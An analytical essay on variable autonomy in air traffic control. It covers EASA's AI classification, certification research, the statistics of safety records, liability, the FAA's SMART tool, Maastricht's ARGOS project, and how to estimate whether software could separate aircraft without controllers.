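EASA classifies AI systems by their relationship to the person using them. The levels below come from its 2024 guidance, except Level 0, which comes from a summary that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without a link to decisions |
| 1A | Augments the person's own abilities |
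| 1B | Helps the person choose decisions and actions |
| 2A | Cooperates: can decide and act under the person's oversight, with a predefined division of tasks |
| 2B | Collaborates: can decide and act under the person's oversight, with a division of tasks that changes in real time |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision |

Cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B) both have a fixed allocation *scheme*, which is the full set of tasks that either the person or the AI may do. They differ in the allocation *pattern*, which is who does which of those tasks at a given moment. The pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B.

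For example, a centre's scheme might contain routine transfers, weather messages and level changes for flights crossing the sector. A rule that always gives transfers and weather messages to the software would be a predefined pattern. The pattern would be dynamic if the software and the controller agreed during a busy spell that the software should also handle level changes. Turns are outside the scheme, so they would stay with the controller in both cases. The fixed scheme helps testers because it limits how many ways of dividing the work they have to examine.

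For collaboration, EASA also expects the person and the AI to share a picture of the situation, communicate and solve problems together. CODA is hard to place because it moves tasks in real time, as at 2B, but follows a rule written in advance and doesn't discuss strategy with the controller. A developer could reasonably argue for either level.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 has larger consequences. At Level 2 the person keeps full oversight, can override the AI at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3 the AI has full authority, and EASA wrote in 2024 that guidance for this level would have to consider how the transfer affects accountability. If a system moved between 2B and 3A during a shift, the rules on who is accountable for a clearance might also change. The veto window makes the boundary less clear because it nominally fits Level 2, but nobody oversees a clearance if its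 countdown expires without the controller seeing it.

EASA's 2024 guidance also limited which functions AI could perform. It ruled out supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, for components at the two highest assurance levels for air traffic software. It accepted unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at a much lower level. Software that issues separation clearances by itself would probably need one of the two highest levels, so the guidance gave it no clear route to approval.

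In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the guidance and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and concepts) and Level 3, including operations with no person present. The announcement mentions no extension to systems that keep learning in service, and adding reinforcement learning does not imply one, because a model trained that way can be frozen before use.

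Guidance helps applicants prepare, but binding rules take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that these cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not appeared by September.

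The European Union has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A centre planning variable autonomy can therefore see roughly what evidence EASA will want, but has no finished set of European AI rules for air traffic control to follow.

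### What HUCAN found about changing modes

HUCAN, a European research project on certifying advanced automation, examined aspects of approval that technical tests can miss. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues applied the EASA and SESAR classifications to four concepts for using airspace more flexibly. They found the classification levels ambiguous for decision support and for detection and prediction functions. They considered liability risks particularly relevant where a system moves between full automation and collaboration with a person, and called for clear protocols and timely human intervention.

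They also described a "human gap" in current approaches to certification, which treat trust and accountability as general principles without turning them into specific tests. Traditional safety analysis does not fill this gap. A fault tree, for example, traces how component failures combine to cause an accident, but is poorly suited to a controller whose response depends on what happened five minutes earlier. In the interrupted veto window example, the controller could misunderstand which clearances were going out even if every component worked as designed.

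They also conclude that certification should depend on how and where a centre uses a system, because that use may vary between locations. This supports a central part of the licensing proposal. Under that approach, approval at Maastricht would not automatically count in Rome, where the sectors and working methods differ. The drawback is that each centre would have to repeat some of the human testing.

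*HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, describes the project's later work, which treats certification as a process that continues through a system's life. Developers using its method identify normal variations and rare disturbances, build critical scenarios from them, assess the results and change the design before trying again. For variable autonomy, they could combine a busy radio, a late forecast change and a drop from level 6 to level 5, first on paper and then with controllers in a simulator. Finding the interrupted countdown at the design stage would be much cheaper than finding it just before approval.

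An expert group that included regulators and developers thought the approach was sound, but developers found it difficult to apply and asked for practical instructions. The project's toolbox of 15 methods has none for checking how a model learned, because other groups already had methods for that. Lanzi and colleagues warn against extending requirements written for supervised learning to generative AI and agents trained by reinforcement learning. HUCAN's findings are mostly analysis and expert opinion. The project identified changing modes as a risk but did not measure how often a change goes wrong.

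### What a year without a serious event proves

Even a long safe record cannot fully settle what tests leave open, as can be shown with simple statistics. EUROCONTROL (2026) reports that its Maastricht centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 and recorded "no significant safety events", but even a record of this size is limited evidence.

Suppose each flight has the same probability *p* of a serious event, and flights are independent. The probability that *n* flights all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

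(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If Maastricht went one year without a serious event, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 3 divided by 1,829,242, or about one event in 610,000 flights. At the centre's present traffic, the average could therefore still be nearly three serious events a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million flights, the centre would need 30 million flights without an event, which would take more than 16 years.

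The calculation also assumes that:

- the risk stays the same, although staff, traffic and software all change;
- flights are independent, although one wrong wind forecast can affect dozens of them at once;
- the centre notices and records every serious event;
- nobody chose the year because it was a good one.

The result describes the whole centre, where controllers made the decisions with help from tools such as LORD, so it isn't evidence that software could have made those decisions. It also doesn't mean that the true risk is as high as the bound, because other evidence, such as earlier years and the system's layers of protection, may give good reasons to think the risk is much lower.

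Variable autonomy makes the problem worse because it divides the record into smaller parts. If the centre gave 1% of its flights to software for a year and nothing went wrong, the bound for those flights would be about one failure in 6,100 flights. If the software returned control at short notice 300 times during that year, also without a failure, the bound would be one failure in 100 handovers. The other 1.8 million flights would provide almost no evidence about those handovers. A substantial software update would weaken the evidence further, since the earlier flights used a different version.

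Events that come before an accident are more common than accidents, so centres can learn from them sooner. Three exam exercises without a loss of separation are statistically compatible with a loss in up to 63% of exercises (using the exact formula, because 3/*n* works only for large *n*). The instructors learned much more by watching how Hawk kept the aircraft apart, and counted six failures to ensure separation.

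A centre could do the same with transfers of authority by recording how many seconds a controller had left to resolve a conflict after taking it over, how often a veto came just too late, and how often the controller and the software both gave instructions to the same flight. These figures could reveal a bad transition within weeks, but a centre would still depend on independent backups for faults that give no sign before they cause an accident.

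## The case for variable autonomy as a permanent arrangement

Variable autonomy takes many more test runs than a fixed level, and every change of level risks a mismatch between what the controller expects and what the software does. A centre might accept these drawbacks for a few years on the way to full autonomy. Keeping variable autonomy permanently requires reasons that would still apply if full autonomy never arrived, or if nobody wanted it.

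Kistan and colleagues called variable autonomy an end-goal in its own right. Four premises together make a reasonable case for that view:

- Traffic and its difficulty fluctuate, so no single level suits a whole day.
- People and machines fail in different situations, so each should have authority where it does better.
- People keep their skills only by using them, so they need some of the work even when software could do it.
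- Someone must be answerable for the outcome, and that person needs real authority.

People often use the same premises to defend a fixed rule that a person always decides. This rule limits the software to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where it acts only after a person approves. Variable autonomy can sometimes go higher, for instance to level 6 during a traffic peak.

Only one of the premises, the need for someone answerable, directly supports the fixed rule that reserves every decision for the controller. Fluctuating traffic is a reason against the rule, because the controller sometimes has no time to decide. If software does better than people in some situations, the rule gives up that advantage. The need for practice is a reason to leave people some of the decisions, but not all of them. A centre can also combine the fixed rule with variable autonomy. CODA, for example, leaves every separation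 decision to the controller and varies only who does the routine tasks.

### Traffic that rises and falls

Suppose a controller works best with 8 to 14 aircraft, and a sector holds 8 at night, 12 by day and 20 at the peaks. Software that always manages half of them leaves the controller with 4, 6 and 10, which is too few except at the peaks. Without software, the controller has a comfortable number until the peak, when 20 is too many. If the software takes 8 aircraft at the peak and none at other times, the controller has 8, 12 and 12, which is always within the range.

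Centres can already handle peaks by splitting the sector, so that two controllers have ten aircraft each. This requires a second controller, and WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short. Sectors also can't shrink indefinitely, because each new boundary requires more coordination.

This reason for variable autonomy becomes weaker as flow managers get better at flattening the peaks in advance, but no schedule can prevent thunderstorms, emergencies or a pilot's sudden request to divert.

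The example also assumes that delegating eight flights removes eight flights' worth of work, but the workload ratings in the first Delft experiment give reason to doubt this.

### Different weaknesses and the price of switching

Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, describe an image recognition system that looks for debris on runways. Its accuracy was about 94%, but it found 1,566 objects and missed 215, about 12% of the total, and reported 134 that did not exist. Drogoul and Palanque point out that this is poor for a safety-critical system. It does not show that people and machines have different weaknesses, because an inspector driving along a wet runway also misses objects. Showing that would require evidence that the inspector misses different ones.

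Even when the weaknesses differ, moving authority to whoever does better has a price. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Errors per 1,000 conflicts | Routine conflicts | Unusual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 2 | 5 |
| Software | 1 | 20 |

In 10,000 conflicts, of which 1,000 are unusual, the controller alone makes 23 errors and the software alone makes 29. If the software handles the routine conflicts and the controller handles the unusual ones, together they make 14.

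If authority passes to the controller and back for every unusual conflict, there are 1,000 round trips, and the gain disappears if about one in 111 of them causes an error. If the unusual conflicts come in storms that each produce 50, only 20 round trips are necessary, and the gain disappears if nine of them cause an error. The risk of errors from mode changes is therefore a strong objection to frequent switching, but a much weaker one to switching for a whole storm or night.

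The other objection is that machines may become better than controllers in every situation. If the software's error rate in unusual conflicts fell from 20 to 5 per 1,000, the software alone would make 14 errors, as many as the mixed arrangement makes before counting handover errors. With any further improvement, the software alone would be safer. The errors software makes today are therefore weak evidence for a permanent arrangement.

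The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) argues in *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), its guide to designing control-room technology, that automation can exist only where someone fully controls the context, and that nobody does in aviation. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so people have to complete the design when something unexpected happens.

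The claim that software will meet surprises is convincing, but people's training does not cover every situation either, and software that learns general patterns is not limited to the cases its designers listed. Variable autonomy would make sense as a permanent arrangement only if people continued to handle surprises better than machines, even when they were not controlling the traffic as the surprise occurred.

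### Practice as a reason to vary autonomy

The mixed arrangement in the example leaves routine work to the machine and rare, complex cases to the controller. IFATCA criticises this division because it makes controllers passive and unable to take a meaningful part when the technology can't handle a situation. In the example, if controllers who had stopped handling routine conflicts made 14 errors per 1,000 unusual conflicts instead of 5, the arrangement would be no better than the controller alone.

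Based on error rates alone, the software should handle all the routine conflicts, but controllers need some of them for practice. Suppose controllers take 900 of the 9,000 routine conflicts. Their error rate on these is one per 1,000 higher than the software's, so this adds 0.9 errors on average. The practice is worth it if it prevents their error rate in unusual conflicts from rising by just one per 1,000.

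This suggests a trigger based on recent practice. If a controller has resolved few conflicts by hand this month, the software could leave the next suitable ones to the controller, in moderate traffic and at a time known in advance. Such a trigger needs no body sensors and leaves plenty of time to prepare. The objection is that the controller would be practising on flights with real passengers when software could do the work more safely.

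A simulator avoids that problem and can also present failures that a centre would never create on purpose. IFATCA's policy, set out in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), is that controllers should take a refresher course that includes simulation at least once a year. If a centre does not provide the necessary training and skills fade, IFATCA wants it to reduce traffic after a system failure to what its controllers can still handle. Simulators can probably preserve much of the skill, but a yearly course seems too little for controllers who otherwise only monitor the system.

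Controllers' need for practice does not by itself justify making variable autonomy permanent, because their skills matter only if they may have to take over. If a reliable backup program could safely clear the sector of aircraft, controllers would no longer need that skill. IFATCA partly concedes this in its paper, where it compares the change to the arrival of radar and accepts that the loss of some skills may turn out not to matter, but adds that it is very hard to say which ones.

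### Who answers for the outcome

In its guide, IFATCA holds that only people can be responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how to delegate authority to technology. But it spreads responsibility over operators, supervisors, designers, decision makers and politicians, so the responsible person need not be the controller at the screen. IFATCA's 2025 paper also considers whether liability could shift from operators to technology providers. A company could accept responsibility for a fully autonomous system, so the need for a responsible party does not rule out full autonomy.

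Keeping a person in the arrangement does not guarantee useful oversight, either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways human oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and overrides it. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, to the point where person and system together do better than either alone.

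Each of these can fail, and overseers can add errors of their own. Most seriously, Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. A controller with one second to veto a turn is in this position. Variable autonomy helps only if controllers have enough time and knowledge of the traffic whenever they are held answerable.

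IFATCA's policy is that controllers should bear less responsibility as the level of automation rises and their ability to intervene falls. This is fair, but hard to apply when the level changes several times an hour. The centre would need to agree in advance who is responsible at each level, and record the level in force for each clearance.

Even with such a record, controllers may still face more blame for rejecting an automated system's advice than for following it. Under IFATCA's policy, a controller is not responsible when an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation. But IFATCA expects that a controller who rejects optional advice will most likely be blamed if aircraft then get too close. That gives controllers a reason to accept advice they doubt, which weakens the human check that both the fixed rule and variable autonomy rely on. IFATCA therefore wants controllers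 to be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled.

### Paying for people who may rarely take over

Suppose a group of sectors needs ten controllers at peak traffic when people do all the work, and four when software does part of it. A centre that promises to return all the traffic to people at any moment must still keep ten on duty, so it saves no wages. If it keeps only four, it needs a backup program or a way to reduce traffic quickly to fulfil that promise.

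As software improves, the expense of training controllers to take over becomes harder to defend. IFATCA cites Bainbridge's observation that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If controllers take over once a year instead of 100 times and their training costs the same, the training cost per takeover is 100 times as high. A manager looking for savings will notice this long before an accident shows why the training was needed.

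Variable autonomy has an advantage over a fixed high level of automation because the controllers on standby also handle some of the traffic by hand, train newcomers and cover for absent colleagues. This work may justify part of the cost, but a centre that adopted software because it could not find enough controllers would still be short of them.

Staffing is already in dispute in the United States, where people make all the separation decisions. The FAA's (2026) workforce plan, released in May, combines faster hiring with "optimizing controller efficiency" and modernisation. FLYING's *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says* reports that the plan also lowers the target for the number of certified controllers. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), says it had no part in the change and disputes the staffing model behind it. A permanent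 fallback would have to stay staffed through many such budget decisions.

### The FAA's promise and the SMART tool

The US government has said it will keep people in charge. When the FAA launched SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that "it's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America", according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

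SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours, days or weeks ahead. It then recommends changes to routes and departure times. The aim is to reduce delays and cancellations, and FedScoop notes that the tool is not meant to improve safety.

SMART does not carry out its own recommendations. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. The tool does not resolve conflicts between aircraft or issue clearances. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description, calls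 it a planning layer and states that controllers remain responsible for separation.

On Sheridan's scale, this is roughly level 4, and no trigger moves it higher. SMART is therefore an example of the fixed rule, and its record is not evidence of whether variable autonomy works. Duffy's promise is also vague, because a person who oversees a fully automated sector and can switch it off could be said to manage the airspace. The statement about responsibility for separation is more specific, but it leaves open how many of the controllers' decisions software could later take over.

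On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en-route centres. By then staff had used the tool to change the routes of 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total of 30 hours saved, and staff might have rerouted some of the flights anyway.

Several groups of lawmakers objected to the speed of the launch. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that lawmakers asked in one letter who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. This is a fair question even for a planning tool. Suppose managers in three other offices approve new routes that send too many aircraft into one sector, and the overloaded controller misses a conflict. The controller is responsible for separation, but the managers approved the routes that caused the overload.

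AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that another letter, in late November, requested evidence of validation and details of what would happen if SMART failed. Officials had said that the tool went through phased testing and that employees received training before the expansion, according to Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

In the statement quoted by WVIA, NATCA said that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so could not speak to its effect on controllers' work. The union neither endorsed SMART nor called it unsafe. NATCA's *We Guide You Home* (2025) supports both modernisation and more hiring. Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* reports that the union wants technology to support controllers' experience, training and judgement. Variable autonomy could meet that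 condition, depending on how much say controllers have in its design.

### A permanent team or a stage

IFATCA's official policy is the fixed rule that AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (the air traffic controller). Its other documents are less strict. The 2024 guide lets people delegate to technology when they are confident that it will help, which resembles adaptable automation. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2025) calls for everyone involved to discuss, during design and integration, whether the AI or the controller is in control, a question the fixed rule would already have settled.

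In a system with variable autonomy, naming one holder of authority is not enough. The designers also have to decide who can change the level of autonomy, who has control during the change, and what happens to a clearance that is already counting down.

IFATCA wants people and technology to work together permanently, with the person always in control, and recommends abandoning levels of automation. It objects that the usual scales, including an earlier one from SESAR, end in full automation and present the removal of the operator as the goal. The claim about the goal seems too strong, since a scale can include full automation without anyone recommending it. Abandoning levels would also make it harder to specify what a trigger changes.

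Drogoul and Palanque are more open to moving beyond the human-machine team. They describe seven relationships between person and system, according to who has control, authority and responsibility. At one end, the person creates the system and everything it produces. In the middle, the two are partners, and at the other end these roles are reversed from the first. They expect European regulators to allow only the first three in the coming years. In these, the system at most assists a human supervisor.

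They think full autonomy is possible, but that problems with deployment, robustness and safety will prevent its early use where safety is critical. Solving those problems would remove their objection but not IFATCA's, which also depends on the view that only people can be held accountable for the outcome.

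## Does variable autonomy lead to acceptance of full autonomy?

A centre could have good reasons to keep variable autonomy without ever moving closer to full autonomy. Kistan and colleagues went further, calling it a key step toward the acceptance of fully autonomous systems. Acceptance means only that people allow a system to operate. It is justified when they also have good evidence that the system is safe enough without them. People can accept a dangerous system or reject a safe one, just as they can misjudge which systems to trust.

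Kistan and colleagues did not spell out their reasoning, but the claim needs roughly four premises:

1. Controllers, regulators and the public would not accept a direct jump to full autonomy.
2. Working with variable autonomy gives people trust that the software deserves.
3. Evidence gathered while people stand by still holds when nobody does.
4. The intermediate stage is itself safe enough.

If people would accept a direct move to full autonomy, variable autonomy is unnecessary as an intermediate stage. If they would not, it can lead to acceptance as long as experience with the software makes them trust it, even if it does not deserve their trust. That acceptance is justified only if the software deserves the trust, the evidence gathered under variable autonomy also applies to full autonomy, and nobody has to run unacceptable risks along the way.

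### Would people refuse a direct jump?

Around 2000, EUROCONTROL investigated automated assistants that advised controllers on how to resolve conflicts, a much smaller step than full autonomy. According to *Machine Learning and Cognitive Ergonomics in Air Traffic Management*, controllers never accepted them. This might suggest that controllers would reject full autonomy even more firmly.

More automation is not always less acceptable to controllers. They have to check each piece of advice, which can take as long as solving the conflict themselves, but they don't have to approve every clearance for a flight that the software manages alone. In the first Delft experiment, six Maastricht controllers delegated flights freely, so they were open to more automation than the old assistants offered. De Rooij concludes that controllers will hand over individual flights if they are routine and the software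 is capable enough. However, most of the six rejected the idea of giving the computer full autonomy over a whole sector next to theirs.

Kistan and colleagues do not report how good the assistants' advice was, so the controllers may have rejected useful tools or poor ones.

Cars provide better evidence that people can accept a jump. On the car industry's scale, a Level 3 car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over, while a Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within a defined area. Tesla has gradually extended what its driver assistance can do. Waymo instead stopped developing Level 3 systems and aimed directly for Level 4, as de Rooij recounts. Its taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain urban areas. No car maker has reached Level 5, where a car could drive anywhere at any time.

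Waymo's customers did not have to spend years sharing control with the car before riding without a driver, but the company did have test drivers supervise its cars during development before it removed them. A driverless taxi that can't handle a situation can usually stop at the side of the road, whereas an airliner has to keep flying, and the software that separates it from other traffic has to keep working or pass the job to something else.

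Airliners, however, are evidence that variable autonomy may not lead to full autonomy. Early autopilots held an aircraft's attitude and heading, while modern ones follow complete routes. Pilots hand over control for long stretches and often return to a lower level of automation when something abnormal happens. This is effectively variable autonomy, and after decades of it airliners still have pilots. Dubois writes in *Daily Memo* that advanced cockpit automation has been losing momentum in Europe, although control centres may automate further in the coming decades.

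The taxi example casts doubt on whether variable autonomy is always necessary for people to accept full autonomy, and the cockpit example on whether familiarity alone is enough. Variable autonomy may still be necessary in some cases without being sufficient.

The three groups in the first premise also accept autonomy for different reasons. Controllers can ignore a tool they dislike, and regulators can withhold approval. Passengers never see the software that separates their aircraft from others, so experience with variable autonomy cannot change their minds directly. They would have to rely on the safety record and on what controllers and regulators tell them.

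### Maastricht's choice between two paths

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany, has considered this choice more explicitly than most. *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a set of slides from the centre, traces its ARGOS project to the idea of a system that could control traffic between 1 and 3 a.m. A 2017 study at the centre had found that each further step of automation brought more problems, and raised the question of whether it was a myth that automating tasks piece by piece would eventually lead to full automation.

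The slides compare two paths:

- Path A gives software more and more functions in all traffic. On the way, it passes through a stage in which the software makes most decisions and people monitor it.
- Path B fully automates a restricted part of the traffic early and then gradually expands that part, to avoid the monitoring stage.

The centre chose Path B. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* presents the same comparison under a heading about autonomous cars. The argument is by analogy, and neither set of slides reports an experiment that compared the paths.

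ARGOS is meant to automate planning before flights arrive, help controllers decide and act in complex traffic, and control basic traffic by itself. For each flight, the software looks for a direct route to the exit point, an early climb and a late descent, all without conflicts. It also puts flights in order at the sector's exit.

ARGOS requires more separation between aircraft the further ahead it forecasts, because forecasts become less certain. In the 2019 slides, the minimum was 5 nautical miles at present and 6.5 nautical miles eight minutes ahead. Hendrickx's later slides raise the second figure to 8, doubling the extra margin from 1.5 to 3 nautical miles. The wider margin makes forecast errors less dangerous but rules out some routes that would have been safe.

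De Rooij describes how the work would change at each of the project's own levels.

| ARGOS level | What the software does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no control | Controls all flights |
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves, rejects or requests changes |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls the rest and can take flights back |
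| 3 | Controls all flights and raises an alert near its limits | Monitors when asked, or takes flights back |
| 4 | Controls all flights | Has no role |

Path B rejects raising the level for all traffic in small steps, but it still uses variable autonomy, because at level 2 the set of flights under the software's authority changes during a shift. The programme chose the jump but still expects its controllers to need some preparation, so the centre plans to introduce level 1 gradually to let them come to trust the software before it gets flights of its own.

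### How to tell simple traffic from complex traffic

A basic flight, such as one that crosses the sector at a steady level, needs little attention. A complex flight might change level several times and come near several other aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL, 80% of the traffic at Maastricht climbs or descends, so if only level flights counted as basic, the software would get about a fifth of the traffic. In 2019 the centre was training a machine learning model to find a better boundary between basic and complex flights.

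In another of his experiments, de Rooij asked 15 controllers to rate the complexity of 36 flights, each added to a picture of real traffic. Despite personal differences, the controllers reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights. They mostly pointed to the same neighbouring aircraft as the source of difficulty, especially aircraft with overlapping altitudes that came within 10 miles. One set of rules could therefore probably serve all controllers, which would make the software easier to predict and certify.

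The boundary does not have to be perfect. Sending a simple flight to the controller by mistake adds a little work, but sending a complex one to the software could be dangerous, so a cautious centre would leave every doubtful flight with the controller. It would also have to reassess flights along the way, since a storm or a pilot's request can make a simple flight complex within minutes.

Progress has been slower than the centre once imagined. The 2019 slides include a sketch of future operations dated 12 December 2028, with basic and complex traffic handled separately. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes the system as a vision and gives night traffic as an example of when it might act alone. The factsheet is undated and may predate LORD, since it says current tools only detect conflicts. But Carvell and colleagues called ARGOS a prototype in January 2026, and EUROCONTROL's outlook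 for that year listed automation among the technologies Maastricht wanted to explore.

*EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* (Orban, 2026) reports that the centre handled 842,259 flights between May and September 2026. With traffic about the same as the year before, the centre reduced delays without waiting for ARGOS.

Aircraft equipment is another limit. After ARGOS sends a new route, it is meant to check that route against the path the aircraft reports by data link. In 2024, about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights had the necessary connection. The centre expected 800 in 2026, still only about one flight in seven.

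Liability would change too. Hendrickx expects it to shift from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence to defective products. That could make controllers more willing to accept ARGOS, because they would be less afraid of being blamed for its mistakes. Wanting that protection would be reasonable, but the change in liability would not make the software safer.

### Experience raises trust, but is the trust warranted?

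Some of the controllers in the first Delft experiment were still sceptical after a short training session, but by the end of their 90-minute run they reported a great deal of trust in the computer. De Rooij concludes that first-hand experience is essential for trust and acceptance. That is a fair reading for acceptance, given how small the group was.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the trust was warranted, because the researchers deliberately excluded automation failures, which left controllers unable to learn where the software fails. In the larger experiment, one failure occurred by accident when a flight under the computer's control did not carry out a climb. An alert appeared in the flight's label, but most controllers were surprised and could not immediately tell whether the computer, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. Nobody measured their reactions systematically,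 so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that they had learned to work with the computer without learning how to diagnose it.

ARGOS would make learning from experience even harder. The EUROCONTROL slides describe the controller as "barely in the loop" for basic traffic and unaware of some of the software's decisions and actions. This is deliberate, because much of the benefit comes from freeing the controller's attention, but it leaves the controller with little basis for judging the software.

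The reply in the slides is that controllers already do not follow every aircraft at every moment, and that ARGOS will be able to bring them back in when necessary. The first point seems right, but the experiments on taking over from automation show that bringing controllers back in is difficult.

People who learn to trust the software on quiet nights can also come to trust it in busier traffic. The centre could address this by giving the software one more kind of traffic at a time, and running new tests and planting faults before each expansion. The trust would then be warranted, but mainly because of the tests.

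If controllers come to accept autonomy mainly through tests, live operation with variable autonomy may matter less than the argument assumes. In June 2026, NATS described how a working group of European control providers uses prototypes, from quick sketches to realistic simulations, to involve controllers and build confidence before deployment. Controllers can learn a good deal about an autonomous system this way while people still make every decision about real traffic.

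Developers sometimes move from autonomy toward decision support, and an agent that has worked well alone may end up advising controllers. Kent and colleagues built Mallard to choose and issue clearances by itself in a simulator, but they present its design as a route to better decision support.

### Count the rescues and replay them

Suppose software and controllers together handle 100,000 conflicts without a loss of separation, and the centre now wants to remove the controllers. It needs to know what would have happened without them, but its record covers only conflicts that the software and controllers handled together.

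To find out whether the software could have resolved conflicts without help, a control centre has to identify every conflict in which a controller stepped in. It then recreates the traffic in a simulator as it was just before the controller acted, and lets the software carry on alone. Each replay should run many times with different winds and pilot delays, because a single run could end well by luck.

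| What happened | Conflicts | Expected losses of separation without the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The software resolved the conflict alone | 99,000 | 0 |
| The controller vetoed or changed a clearance | 600 | 12 |
| The controller took the flight back early | 300 | 9 |
| The controller moved a different aircraft | 100 | 4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 25 |

If *f* is the number of losses that actually happened, *p*ᵢ is the share of replays of rescue *i* that end in a loss, and *n* is the number of conflicts, the estimated rate without people is

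(*f* + Σ*p*ᵢ) / *n* = (0 + 25) / 100,000

or one loss in 4,000 conflicts. Applied to the clean record, the statistical bound from the discussion of testing gives at most about one in 33,000. That bound is correct for the team, but the software alone would do about eight times worse.

The centre also has to log more than vetoes and changed clearances, because those alone would reveal only 12 of the 25 expected losses. When a controller moves a different aircraft, the software's own log may not show that a person solved the software's problem. Taking a flight back early can look like personal preference. The Delft controllers often took flights back briefly just to give shortcuts, and a log of transfers alone could not distinguish those from rescues.

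Controllers sometimes help the software too early for anyone to count it as a rescue. For example, a controller may send a flight on a shortcut at the sector boundary, so that a conflict 15 minutes later never arises. A replay that starts just before an intervention misses this earlier help, because it begins with traffic that people have already kept in order. The centre should therefore also simulate whole shifts with the software in control from the start. Pepper and colleagues report that their simulator runs at 200 times real time. At that speed, an eight-hour shift takes less than two and a half minutes, and 1,000 shifts take 40 hours.

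Controllers can make the software's record look worse as well as better. They sometimes intervene when the software had a good plan, and their clearances can put their flights in conflict with the software's, which could not happen if the software handled every flight. The replays should include these cases, because leaving them out would mean assuming that every intervention was an improvement.

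These results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it assumes the same wrong climb rates as the software, the replays will miss the same errors. One useful check is to replay conflicts that the software actually resolved alone. The simulator is too pessimistic if it predicts losses of separation in many of them, and too optimistic if it shows aircraft passing miles apart in what were really near misses.

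A live trial could add evidence by gradually increasing the time a controller needs to step in. On quiet nights, with an independent backup running, a controller could first watch the screen, then sit nearby and respond only to alarms, and later work in another room. If the number of close calls stayed the same at each step, the controller was probably contributing little on those nights. If it rose, the centre could go back a step. Either result would apply only to similar traffic. Full autonomy might bring denser traffic, since the centre would no longer have to limit it to what controllers could safely take over.

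Evidence gathered while controllers are standing by can therefore partly apply to full autonomy, if someone does this work. But people may accept full autonomy even if no one does it. A centre could report handling 100,000 conflicts without a loss of separation and persuade almost everyone, even though controllers had prevented 25 losses.

### Is the intermediate stage safe enough?

The people who stand by may also become less able to help. De Rooij reports that controllers noticed their skills fading during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little traffic, and spent more time in the simulator to stay proficient. Hendrickx also mentions the boredom of that period and the intensive training that Maastricht used to maintain competence. These accounts show that skills can fade in experienced staff and that a centre can do something about it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the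 pandemic reduced all traffic, whereas ARGOS would leave controllers with the complex flights.

In 2023, Young and Stanton proposed that people should stay heavily involved in a function until software can perform it without them, and that the change should then happen in one step. They call this the cliff-edge principle. Before that change, software can gather and analyse information, but people should make most of the decisions. Applying the principle to a whole control centre could delay higher automation by decades. De Rooij suggests applying it to a subset of flights, which is essentially what Path B does.

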